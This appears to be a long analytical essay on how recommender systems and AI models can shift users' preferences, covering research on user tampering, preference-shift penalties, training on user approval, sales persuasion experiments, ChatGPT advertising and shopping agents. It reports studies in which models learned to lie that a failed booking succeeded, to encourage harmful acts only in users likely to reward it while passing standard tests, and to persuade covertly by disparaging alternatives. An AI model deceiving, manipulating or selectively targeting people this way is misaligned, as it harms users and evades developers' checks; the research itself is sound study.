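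A company creates a similar outer loop when it tries several versions of a feed for a month and keeps whichever gets the most clicks. Each version may be optimized only for the next click, but the company chooses between them on a month's results. So even if each service is limited to a short task, the company's selection among services can still favour effects that take longer.

### Polarising users to please them later

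Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, use the term "user tampering" for recommendations that manipulate people's opinions and so increase their later engagement. They say a system exploits user tampering if its recommendations differ from those it would have learned to make in a world where recommendations had no effect on later preferences.

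In one simulation, a system recommended 30 articles to each user, choosing from left-wing, centrist and right-wing ones. A strongly left-wing user began with a 40 percent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 percent chance of clicking on any other. Some research has found that posts from the other side can harden people's views, so the simulation made users keener on their own side's articles each time they were shown an opposing one. The system had data only on how many articles of each kind it had shown and how many the user had clicked, not on the user's opinions.

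With left-wing users, the system spent roughly the first quarter of the session testing their reactions to centrist and left-wing articles. In the second quarter, it mostly showed them right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on. In the second half, when these users had become more partisan, it showed them left-wing articles. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It had no way to polarise centrists, so it showed them what they already liked.

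The manipulation gained the system very little. A simple strategy that recommended sources at random for ten rounds, then stuck with the most successful one, got about as many clicks. But when Kasirzadeh and Evans repeated the training, the system kept settling on the polarising strategy, so a developer could end up with a manipulative recommender without making much money from it. The experiments with feeds on Facebook and Instagram suggest that real users may also be harder to influence than simulated ones.

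### Predicting how tastes will shift

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to estimate, before a company releases a new recommender, how it would change users' tastes. The researchers train a model on records of what users saw and chose, then use it to simulate how the same users' tastes would develop under different recommenders. For comparison, they also simulate a recommender that picks items at random, as a rough stand-in for having no recommender.

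The researchers tested the idea on simulated users, whose true tastes they could look up. The table shows how well three recommenders did when the items those users chose were judged against different sets of tastes.

| Tastes used to judge the items | Looks one step ahead | Looks many steps ahead | Many steps, with a penalty for shifting tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
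| Users' initial tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Tastes they would have had with random items | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The recommender that looked many steps ahead got 31 percent more engagement than the one that looked a single step ahead, but it did so by moving users towards tastes that made them more predictable. The items users then chose had slightly negative value when judged by their initial tastes. The penalty reversed this with a modest loss of engagement, though the good scores in the last column are partly due to training, which rewarded those same measures.

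Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation to reward manipulation. They also had to assume a rule connecting tastes to choices, because nobody can observe tastes directly. When they used the trained model instead of the users' true tastes, it ranked the recommenders in the right order but overestimated the worst one's score by initial tastes, putting it at 1.28 when the true figure was −0.08.

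### Which tastes should an AI system serve?

Even perfect knowledge of how tastes will change wouldn't tell a developer which tastes the system should satisfy. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give this problem a mathematical form. The usual model of a learning system has a single reward function, which scores each outcome. Theirs has a whole family of reward functions and lets the system's actions determine which one the person holds:

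T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)  and  R_θ(s, a, s′)

Here s is the state of the world, a is the system's action, and θ is the person's state of mind, including tastes, beliefs or moods that affect how the person judges things. T is the probability that the action leads to a new state s′ of the world and a new state of mind θ′. R_θ is the score that someone in state of mind θ gives to what happened. A system influences the person if θ develops differently than it would have if the system had done nothing.

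Suppose an app can either leave a man's tastes alone or change them. Leaving them alone scores 5 a week, whether judged by his old tastes or by the new ones the app could give him. Changing them scores 3 a week by his old tastes and 9 by his new ones. If the app changes them, he keeps his old tastes for the first week and has the new ones after that. The table shows the totals over four weeks under the eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare.

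| Objective | Tastes that count | Leave alone | Change | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those he has each week | 20 | 30 | Change |
| Final reward | Those he ends up with | 20 | 36 | Change |
| Initial reward | Those he started with | 20 | 12 | Leave alone |
| Natural shifts | Those he would have had without the app | 20 | 12 | Leave alone |
| Constrained real-time | Those he has each week, but the app may not alter them | 20 | Not allowed | Leave alone |
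| Myopic | His current tastes, for the first week only | 5 | 3 | Leave alone |
| Privileged | Whichever the designer thinks correct | 20 | 12 or 36 | Depends on the designer |
| Unambiguous desirability | All of them, and none may rate the result worse than inaction | 20 by both | 12 by old, 36 by new | Leave alone |

Recommenders that use reinforcement learning to maximise total clicks roughly follow the first objective, since each click reflects the user's tastes at the time. Under this objective, changing the man over H weeks is worthwhile when

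3 + 9(H − 1) > 5H

which is true for any period of two weeks or more. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases in which tastes can change only once and permanently. If the new tastes allow a higher average score than the old ones, a system that maximises real-time reward will change them as long as it plans far enough ahead.

Training language models on people's ratings is closer to the second objective, because people rate an answer after it has affected them. This objective gives a system even more freedom to influence people, because their earlier judgement is not counted.

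Five of the objectives rule out the change. This seems right if the app would turn the man into a conspiracy theorist, one of the paper's examples. But the same numbers could also describe an app that gets a bored reader to love poetry, in which case all five seem too restrictive. As with Dixit and Norman's two standards, we can't tell from the numbers alone which description is right.

Some of the cautious objectives permit unwanted influence in other cases. If the man is already a conspiracy theorist when he starts using the app, serving his initial tastes means keeping him one, even if he later has doubts. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life. A system that serves his initial tastes will push him to become a poet and keep him one, however miserable he becomes. Serving the tastes he would have had without the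 system leads to the same result.

The myopic objective fails with clickbait, which gets a click now but loses the user's trust later. A system that optimizes only for the next step will always choose it. Optimizing over a longer horizon helps in this case, and avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring that approach.

The constrained objective and unambiguous desirability avoid these mistakes, but often only by ruling out every option except doing nothing. The privileged objective works if the designer picks the right tastes, but it was meant to settle which tastes are right.

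These small invented examples prove that each objective can fail, but not that it usually will. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without a complete theory of whose tastes count. Kanwal and Tran would pay more attention to how a person's preferences develop, including whether the person endorses the changes on reflection.

### Training on users' approval

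Recommenders choose from existing items, but a language model can write something new for each user. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment on what such models learn from users' approval. The researchers repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models.

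In one setting, users asked the assistant to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. Users gave poor ratings when the assistant admitted this, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. The researchers then used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The assistant stopped lying and instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

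In another setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Only 2 percent of them would reward the chatbot for encouraging it. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from clues in their background and encouraged them, but still gave everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language were the same as before the training, so a developer relying on those tests would have missed the problem.

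These conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. When Williams and colleagues tried longer ones, training became unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase significantly. The experiment therefore shows a model learning to exploit people's existing weaknesses, but provides little evidence about whether it could learn to reshape their tastes over months. Its main warning proved relevant within half a year, when OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users.

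### Training to win customers

A seller can also train a model on what persuades people to buy. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small models write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts for simulated audiences. Each model wrote two versions, the audience chose one, and training made the model more likely to write like the chosen version. The table covers the more elaborate method, in which the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o then checked the messages for false or misleading claims.

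| Task and model | Share of contests won against untrained version | Misleading messages before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |

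The models had instructions to stay truthful, but one trained model described a watch case as soft silicone when the product description didn't mention silicone. Real people preferred the trained Llama model's pitches 56.2 percent of the time, so the improvement in persuasion extended beyond simulated customers.

The paper's headline figures sound more alarming than the rates in the table. Its "14.0% rise in deceptive marketing" is the change from 2.28 to 2.60 percent in the first row, or about one more misleading pitch in every 300. It is also unclear how much the deception helped, since Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but won hardly any more often, and Llama's posts became both more popular and more accurate. The clearest warning is that misleading messages nearly tripled in Qwen's social media posts.

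Later experiments with simulated markets suggest something similar. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), pairs of agents competed for clients in 50 bidding scenarios, revising their strategies as they went, and deception prevailed. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) found strategic deception among bargaining agents and warns that the same could happen when companies train agents to maximise financial gain. These agents learned to mislead people about an offer rather than to change what people want. But a buyer who believes a false claim may ask for something she wouldn't otherwise have wanted, as Stigler and Becker's theory of advertising allows.

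### What companies have deployed

Companies already train live systems on users' reactions and future behaviour. YouTube and Meta have led work on recommenders that use reinforcement learning to increase long-term engagement. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward based on the "Love" reactions that people gave to a language model's answers. These reactions were associated with users staying longer. Across ten past updates, the predicted and actual rates of these reactions had a correlation of 0.95. According to the paper, a model trained on this reward alone would put too much weight on a positive tone.

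The most detailed example is Ash, a mental health chatbot from the company Slingshot AI. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict 39 things a user might do after a reply, such as agree, report an insight, end the session or come back within a few days. They combined 26 of these predictions into a score and trained the chatbot to write replies that raised it.

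Before releasing it, they tried other scores on simulated users. Rewarding agreement alone achieved 95 percent of the combined score's predicted gain in return visits. The simulated users also showed fewer signs of distress, but they wrote shorter messages, and Zhu and colleagues concluded that they were disclosing less, not feeling better. A company that tracked only return visits and visible distress could easily have released a system that flattered users, believing that it helped them.

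Slingshot AI used the combined score instead. In a live test, the new version significantly increased long-term return visits and improved signs of therapeutic progress, such as users gaining insights. The test didn't measure users' symptoms. Zhu and colleagues point out that people who use Ash more tend to improve more, but people who are improving may also be more willing to return. The higher return rate could therefore reflect better help, greater dependence or both.

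Developers are also building more detailed models of their users. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) trains recommenders with a model that infers each user's interests, aversions and how they tend to respond, then predicts their reaction to an item. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues proposed using a similar model to catch harmful shifts in users' preferences before a recommender is released. But a recommender trained on such predictions could also learn to cause those shifts if the model captures how people's tastes change and the reward is engagement.

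None of these studies shows a deployed system learning to change people's tastes to make them easier to satisfy later. GPT-4o's flattery shows that training on approval can produce harmful behaviour in a real product, but flattery can appeal to tastes people already have. To show such learning under Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition, a researcher would have to compare the deployed system with one trained on users whose tastes it couldn't affect. Real users like that don't exist, so even a company with complete records would have to simulate them.

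## How strongly can AI assistants steer what people choose?

A company that wants an AI assistant to sell things can tell it to promote a product, without waiting for it to learn persuasion during training. So far, companies that carry advertising in their assistants have mostly sold space around the answers instead. The most detailed experiment on the subject suggests that the difference between these two approaches matters a great deal.

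### How ChatGPT chooses an advertisement

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, for logged-in American adults on its Free and Go plans. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company promised that ads would not influence answers, that it would label them and keep them visually separate, and that advertisers would see only totals such as views and clicks. It also said it would not show ads to anyone it believed was under 18, or near sensitive subjects such as health and politics. Users can turn off personalisation, and those on the Free plan can turn off ads if they accept fewer messages a day.

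The rule about health is hard to apply, because the runner's question about his sore calves could count as medical or sporting. In *OpenAI's New Business Model*, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights asks how ChatGPT could reliably recognise a sensitive topic among billions of personal questions.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how ChatGPT's ad system worked by October. The system turns the conversation into search queries and into lists of numbers that represent its meaning, then looks for matching ads. A language model interprets the chat and selects candidate ads. Other checks remove ads that are irrelevant, break a policy or would exceed an advertiser's budget. An auction determines the winning ad and its price, and another model writes a neutral introduction to the ad, which appears below the answer. The ad system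 uses separate models and code from those that produce the answer.

According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page for advertisers, the company uses a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction". In the textbook form of such an auction, the system multiplies each bid by a measure of relevance, and the highest score wins. The winner then pays just enough to match the runner-up:

price = (runner-up's bid × runner-up's relevance) ÷ winner's relevance

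Suppose relevance means the chance that a viewer will click. A maker of recovery boots bids $5 a click, and 2 percent of viewers would click on its ad. A maker of foam rollers bids only $3, but 4 percent would click. Multiplying the bid by the chance of a click gives the boots a score of 10 cents and the rollers 12, so the rollers win and their maker pays $2.50 a click. This scoring protects people from irrelevant ads by rich companies. But an ad that makes runners anxious about their legs counts as just as relevant as one that tells them something useful, if viewers are equally likely to click on both.

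Advertisers can also ask the system to find people who are likely to buy. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that by the end of August, most campaigns either paid by the click or aimed at outcomes such as purchases. Like the garage that earns more from major repairs, such a system makes money from the sale whether or not the buyer benefits.

### From a test to 89 countries

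OpenAI's advertising business grew quickly. Babu (2026), in *OpenAI's US ad pilot exceeds $100 million in annualized revenue*, reported that the pilot reached that rate in six weeks and had more than 600 advertisers. OpenAI opened a self-service system in May and announced an expansion to 31 European countries in August. By the end of that month it had tens of thousands of advertisers and annualized revenue of $1 billion, and by October its ads reached 89 countries. In early December, OpenAI's chief financial officer said the rate had risen from $2 billion before the holiday season to $3 billion after Cyber Monday, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026).

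These rates scale recent revenue up to a full year, so they overstate a growing business's revenue for the year, especially after a shopping holiday. Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) reports that OpenAI aims for $2.5 billion in advertising revenue in 2026 and $100 billion by 2030. If the annualized rate had been $1 billion from January to August, $2 billion from September to November and $3 billion in December, the year's total would be about $1.4 billion. The true total is probably lower, since the test began only in February.

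OpenAI's incentives are clearer from its 2030 goal of $100 billion a year in ad revenue than from its current rate of $3 billion. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in October, according to *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026). With that many users, $3 billion a year is $2.50 per user, and $100 billion would be about $83. More users and more ads would help OpenAI reach the goal, but it would also need advertisers to pay more per ad, and they pay more for ads that change more decisions.

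There is little public evidence about how many decisions the current ads change. OpenAI cites an online retailer whose sales through the ads were three times its spending on them, while MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) reports that several agencies had just been complaining of no results. The retailer's figure doesn't show how many customers would have bought anyway. eBay had the same problem with search advertising, and it could easily be worse here because these ads target people who are already asking about something similar.

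### What other companies do

Qiu and Mei compared the companies' official positions as of May 2026. Google mixed advertising and answers the most. It could show ads above, below and, in some countries, within AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results. Microsoft put ads below the answers of its Copilot assistant, with a passage in an "ad voice" explaining how the ad related to the conversation. Meta, which may use people's chats with its assistant to target ads elsewhere, did not disclose any paid placement in the chats. Anthropic promised to keep Claude free of ads, including sponsored links beside conversations and paid influence on its answers.

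None of these companies disclosed selling ad space inside the generated sentences, but researchers have designed auctions in which advertisers bid to influence individual words, retrieved passages or whole summaries.

Keeping the advertising code separate from the answering model is a real safeguard, but a company could still train the model to bring in advertising revenue. The NYU Stern Center asks how users could trust a model trained that way. For example, a company might try two versions of its answering model for a month and keep the one that brings in more money. That may be the version that more often turns conversations towards things people can buy, because those conversations attract better-paid ads. This would be an outer loop of the kind that Krueger and colleagues studied. OpenAI says it optimises answers for helpfulness, and there is no sign that it selects models in this way,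 but its users cannot check this.

### Why the deeper levels are harder to detect

Qiu and Mei describe four levels of commercial influence: mentioning a product, framing, redirecting what a person does next, and shaping lasting preferences. Even product mentions, which are visible on the screen, can go unnoticed. They cite an experiment in which 49 percent of people failed to notice ads woven into a chatbot's answers.

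Framing may leave no such trace. Let x be the purchase of one brand of recovery boots, and let X be the subject that an answer dwells on. For a user with preferences u in context c, the chance of a purchase is

P(x | u, c) = Σ P(x | X, u, c) · P(X | u, c)

where the sum runs over all the subjects the answer might dwell on. A sponsor can raise the chance of a purchase by changing only the last term, which is how often each subject comes up.

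Suppose 1,000 runners ask an assistant about sore calves. Without a sponsor, 20 percent of the answers focus on recovery equipment and the rest on stretching and sleep. Of the runners who read about equipment, 10 percent later buy one brand's recovery boots, compared with 1 percent of the others, so the brand gets 28 buyers. If a sponsor's payment raises the share of equipment answers to 60 percent, the brand gets 64 buyers, even though no answer names it and every answer may be accurate.

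An auditor can't tell from one of these answers whether it was sponsored, because one in five unsponsored answers would look the same. The auditor needs a large sample and a baseline for how the assistant would have answered without the payment. That baseline is hard to define, since answers vary with small changes in wording and a model may favour some subjects for reasons unrelated to money. The company also couldn't easily add a "Sponsored" label, since there is no particular sentence to attach it to.

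Qiu and Mei expect dominant companies and industry associations to be the natural buyers of this kind of framing. Like De Beers, they would gain from a larger market even if the assistant never named them.

An assistant might redirect behaviour by suggesting a particular link or follow-up question, or by opening one travel site instead of another, even if the information it gives is perfectly balanced. To detect this, an auditor would have to find out what the user would have done next without the suggestion, and useful advice often looks the same as steering. Perplexity's "Sponsored Follow-Up Questions", which the company has reportedly dropped, were one of the few examples on the market.

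An AI assistant can shape a user's preferences so gradually over months that no single conversation looks odd. For example, an assistant with memory might store a favourable association with a brand and draw on it in every later session. Friends, films and other advertising could also have changed the same preference. To isolate the assistant's effect, researchers would have to follow many people and a comparison group for a long time, and read many private conversations. Qiu and Mei found only limited direct evidence of commercial preference shaping by deployed AI systems, but this could be because it is rare or because nobody can measure it.

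### An experiment with books

Active persuasion is easier to study. For *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Francesco Salvi and two colleagues at Princeton asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book, which they expected to receive, from a catalogue of nearly 5,500. The researchers had randomly designated a fifth of the displayed books as "sponsored". Sponsored books were therefore no better than the others on average, and people choosing without influence would pick one about 20 percent of the time.

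Some participants used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books first. Others talked to an assistant running on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. In one of the assistant's four versions, it showed sponsored books first but described all the books neutrally. In the other three, it was told to persuade people to choose a sponsored book. One of these three carried a warning and "Sponsored" labels, and in another the assistant was also told to hide what it was doing.

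| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping their book after learning of the sponsorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chat, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Chat with persuasion, warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
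| Chat with hidden persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

When the assistant stayed neutral, moving from search to chat made no significant difference (22.4 percent under search, 26.8 percent in chat), though the chat figure was somewhat higher than chance would produce. That figure more than doubled when the assistant was instructed to persuade. The researchers found no significant differences between the five models, so the result doesn't depend on one unusually persuasive model.

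The assistants praised sponsored books with superlatives almost every time and often tied them to what readers had said about themselves. They seldom made outright false claims. Their treatment of the other books seems to have mattered more. Readers were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the assistant raised doubts about the alternatives or described them flatly and briefly. On average, the assistants wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one. The researchers did not control which tactics the assistants used, so they can't be sure that these tactics caused the choices. But the pattern is consistent with misleading readers without lying to them, since a reader who gets a short, dull description of a good novel has no reason to suspect anything.

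The experiment compares persuasion with no persuasion. It doesn't include a human salesperson or a persuasive web page, and a bookseller told to push certain titles might have done just as well. The researchers also asked participants not to look the books up elsewhere, which shoppers at home can do in seconds.

### Is this what companies are selling?

ChatGPT's ads are much closer to the neutral chat than to the persuasive one, and are even easier to ignore because they are labeled, sit below the answer, and don't change its recommendations. The 61.2 percent figure estimates what might happen if a company told its assistant to sell. It does not measure the effect of the ads companies run today.

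The temptation to go further could be strong. Persuasion produced 38.8 more sponsored choices per 100 shoppers than search did. If a $280 pair of recovery boots earned its maker $60 and the same effect held, persuasion would be worth about $23 per shopper to the maker. OpenAI advises advertisers to start by bidding $3 to $5 per click. The effect may well be smaller for the boots than for an e-book, but even a much smaller effect could still be worth more than the price of a click.

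A product that OpenAI is testing narrows the difference. In *Reimagining advertising with AI*, published in September 2026, the company introduced Sponsored Agents. A person who clicks on an ad can then chat with an AI agent that the advertiser sponsors. Choi Hyo-kyung (2026) reported for the Korean news site iNews24 that the test involves some American advertisers, and that OpenAI labels these conversations as advertising and keeps them separate from ChatGPT's own answers and the user's earlier chats.

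Someone who clicks on a boot maker's ad and talks to the company's agent knows roughly whom they are dealing with, whereas the persuasion in the book experiment came from what looked like a neutral adviser. Where a sponsored agent appears on the page will probably matter less than how hard it is allowed to push and whether it is allowed to disparage rival products.

### What labels did

Labels are the usual remedy for hidden advertising, and the law often relies on them. In the book experiment, 61.2 percent of participants chose a sponsored book without a warning and labels, compared with 55.5 percent with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. With about 400 people in each group, the true effect could be anything from a slight increase to a fall of about 12 points. Labels may therefore help a little, but more than half of the participants who saw them still chose a sponsored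 book.

Even with the warning, most people were also unable to say what had happened. Salvi and colleagues asked people whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. Each person's detection score was the share of the books they named that really were sponsored, or zero if they had noticed no bias. In the unlabelled persuasion group, only 22.3 percent noticed any bias, though those who did usually named the right books. With labels, the average detection score rose to 35.1 percent.

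The researchers suggest that people could see a label and still fail this test because they registered the word "Sponsored" without applying it to the assistant's arguments. A label on one book gives readers a reason to discount the praise for that book, but not the doubts the assistant has raised about the other four. Those doubts were the best predictor of the assistant's success. The assistants also kept using the same tactics when labels were present, and sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

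This evidence concerns labels on persuasive conversation. A label on a separate box below an answer is easier to make effective, because the reader can skip the whole box.

### How much did people care about the book?

After choosing, participants could keep their book or take $1 instead. Between 30 and 39 percent kept the book, with no significant differences between the groups. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign of genuine conviction, because people the assistant had only pressured should have given up the book more readily.

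Another possible reading is that most participants evidently didn't care much which book they picked, or whether they got one at all. The books cost $7.40 on average, yet nearly two-thirds of the participants preferred a dollar, and almost everyone took the money when the researchers offered $2 in a pilot. People who are nearly indifferent are much easier to steer, and they have little reason to regret it afterward.

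The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let everyone decide again. In the persuasion groups, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. The fall was just as large among people who had seen the labels all along, which supports the idea that they had not learned from the labels what the assistant was doing. Most people stood by their decision, and among those who had used search, where the sponsored books had only appeared first, hardly anyone changed their mind.

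The same figures show that the assistant redirected demand very effectively, but they give no clear sign that it increased demand. Everyone in the experiment had to choose a book, so the sponsored choices show only that the assistant moved people from one title to another. The choice between a book and a dollar is better evidence of whether people wanted a book at all. Salvi and colleagues had predicted that chatting with an assistant would make people keep their books more often, but they found no significant increase.

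### Donations and opinions

In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations, and that it also out-persuaded champion debaters. The book experiment had no such comparison with humans. The donation result suggests that an openly persuasive AI can influence choices that cost people money, which are harder to dismiss as indifference.

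Covert persuasion looks much weaker than open persuasion. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people. A chatbot argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, without revealing that it was doing so. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation.

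Covert persuasion may be weaker partly because a covert persuader has to wait for the subject to arise and then hold back, while an open one can spend the whole conversation on one question and answer each objection. The book experiment is consistent with this. When the assistants were told to hide their persuasion, they gave up some of their most effective tactics, such as describing the alternatives flatly, and sponsored choices fell from 61.2 to 40.7 percent.

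The result counts against a common fear, that an assistant might quietly change what people believe while helping them with other things. But most people have already heard arguments about economic policy, and they may be easier to influence on subjects they have never considered. A shift of 1 point could also decide a close vote if most voters used the same assistant. Still, this large experiment is evidence against the assumption that months of hidden influence must be more powerful than one frank argument.

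### A choice, a view and a lasting preference

The results for books and for economic policy hardly conflict, because the two are such different targets for persuasion. In the chat versions, each search of the catalogue returned the five closest matches to the reader's request, and the researchers picked one of those at random to sponsor. The assistant therefore had to steer people between books that all more or less suited them, when they had no settled view to defend and little to lose.

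Many purchases are like this. When the runner asks for the best recovery boots under $300 and the shopping agent finds six similar pairs, the system that compares them can probably determine which pair he buys. He may lose very little by it, but the boot makers stand to gain or lose a great deal. If they have to pay to have the assistant recommend their boots, some of that cost is likely to end up in the price. But they are competing over a request he has already made, and the book experiment offers no evidence that an assistant could have changed whether he asked for boots in the first place.

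Views are harder to change because people already have reasons for them, but the 21-point shift after one conversation shows that an assistant can change them by arguing openly. A view about a policy isn't quite a want, but a new belief can also affect what people buy. Stigler and Becker's theory of advertising allows that someone who comes to believe that boots prevent injuries may buy a pair even if their tastes haven't changed. An assistant that argued openly for recovery boots might therefore create new requests, particularly from people who can't check the claim. A donation campaign is already a small example if some of the donors hadn't planned to give.

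There is little evidence on whether AI assistants can change people's preferences lastingly. The book experiment covered a single session, and one donation doesn't show that the donor has become more generous. Qiu and Mei cite research in which conversations with AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, so some effects of open argument last. But those beliefs could be corrected with facts, and there may be no fact that settles whether a man should care about looking like a serious runner.

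The clearest sign that assistants can lastingly change what people want comes from the month-long study by Kirk and colleagues, in which warm chatbots left people more eager for AI companionship. A company could find it easier to build this desire for the assistant itself than a desire for another company's boots, since every conversation lets people try the assistant.

### Can assistants help people choose better?

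The ability to persuade isn't harmful in itself, since an assistant can use it to talk someone out of a conspiracy theory or into giving to a good charity. The Chinese hospital trial and the experiment with flight tables suggest that assistants can also help people resist a seller.

Assistants may also match people with products better than other advertising does. Qiu and Mei cite a year-long analysis of 973 shopping sites, in which visitors who arrived through ChatGPT's unpaid recommendations bought more often than those who came from paid ads on social media. This could be due to better matching, or because someone who asks an assistant about running shoes is usually closer to buying some than someone looking at holiday photographs.

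In the neutral version of the book experiment, where the assistants had no instruction to persuade, they described sponsored and unsponsored books in almost identical language, so the models had no tendency of their own to favour the sponsors. But users can't see which instructions an assistant has received, and they would have found the persuasive version just as pleasant to talk to.

People in all the chat groups were more satisfied with the experience than those who used search. But they were no more confident that their book suited them, and no more likely to expect to read it within a month. Satisfaction with a conversation is therefore poor evidence of a better choice. A stronger test would be to ask people some months later whether they had read the book and liked it. Salvi and colleagues couldn't have run that test properly, because a logistical problem kept them from delivering the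 e-books and they sent people the price of the book instead.

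## Who shapes demand when AI agents search and buy?

In the book experiment, a persuasive assistant had to convince a person, who made the final choice. A shopping agent can make most of that choice itself, so sellers have a reason to try to influence the agent.

Suppose the runner tells his agent, "Get me some good recovery boots for under $300." He has chosen the kind of product and the price limit. He hasn't mentioned pressure, noise, battery life, brand or shop, perhaps because he has no opinion about them. Someone has to decide these too before the agent can buy anything.

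| Step | What the runner leaves open | Who can influence it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Which features matter, and how much | Advertisers and friends, before he asks |
| Questions | Which features the agent asks him about | The agent's developer and its sponsors |
| Retrieval | Which shops and pages the agent reads | Search engines, shops that admit or block agents, and sellers who write the pages |
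| Shortlist | Which boots the agent compares, and in what order | The shop, through its rankings and badges |
| Choice | How the agent weighs price against quality | The developer, through training, and sellers, through their descriptions |
| Payment | Which shops the agent can pay | Shops, card companies and the developer |

### The agent's questions

An agent can fill some of the gaps by asking questions, but its choice of question can favour a seller even if every later step is fair. Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, gives an example with two pairs of headphones. The first pair scores 9 out of 10 on its best feature and 4 on comfort. The second scores 4 on that feature and 10 on comfort, and both score 6 on battery life. An agent that favours the second pair asks whether comfort or battery life matters more. A shopper who cares most about the first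 pair's best feature will truthfully answer "comfort", because the question leaves that feature out. The agent then recommends the second pair, and anyone reading the conversation would think it had followed the shopper's wishes.

Li tried this on simulated shoppers in 40 test cases. The model that made the final recommendation had no information about which product was sponsored. It chose the sponsored product 40 percent of the time after neutral questions and 70 percent after one-sided ones. But the one-sided questions came from a model explicitly instructed to leave out the rival product's main strength. When Li told that model only that the platform would profit from one product, and asked it to stay helpful, no choices changed. The test shows that the method can work but gives no evidence that shopping platforms use it.

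### How a page gets into the answer

An agent that searches the web usually turns the request into search queries, retrieves pages, and has a language model write an answer that cites them. *GEO* (Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "generative engine optimization" for changing web content so that such systems cite or recommend it more often.

They gave GPT-3.5 the top five Google results for each of a large set of queries and had it write answers. They then picked one of the five pages at random, rewrote it in nine different ways, and compared the answers. Their main measure of a page's visibility was

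V = Σ |s| · e^(−pos(s)/n) ÷ (total words in the answer)

where the sum runs over the sentences that cite the page, |s| is the number of words in a sentence, pos(s) is its position and n is the number of sentences. A page scores higher if the answer devotes more words to it and cites it earlier. In an answer with five sentences, each word counts for 0.82 in the first sentence and 0.37 in the last. The researchers then scaled the scores so that those in each answer add up to 100.

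An unaltered page had an average visibility score of 19.3. Adding quotations raised this to 27.2, a 41 percent increase and the source of the often-repeated claim that optimization can raise visibility by "up to 40%". Adding statistics raised the score to 25.2, while stuffing the page with words from the query, an old search-engine trick, lowered it to 17.7. In a smaller test on Perplexity, a commercial service, quotations raised visibility by about a fifth.

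Pages compete for a fixed total of visibility, so one page can gain only if others lose. When all five pages added citations, the page Google had ranked fifth more than doubled its visibility, while the page ranked first lost 30 percent. Aggarwal and colleagues see this as a chance for small websites to compete with large ones.

### Why the gain often shrinks

Every page in this experiment was already in front of the model. Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a survey of 45 studies, points out that a real page has to get that far first:

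P(cited) = P(system searches) × P(page retrieved, given a search) × P(page cited, given retrieval)

In one audit, ChatGPT answered without searching the web 57.8 percent of the time, so the first term, the chance that it searches, was about 0.42. Suppose a page has a 10 percent chance of being retrieved in a search and a 20 percent chance of being cited once retrieved. Its overall chance of being cited is 0.84 percent. If a rewrite raises the chance of citation by 40 percent, to 28 percent, but lowers the chance of retrieval to 7 percent, the overall chance falls to 0.83 percent.

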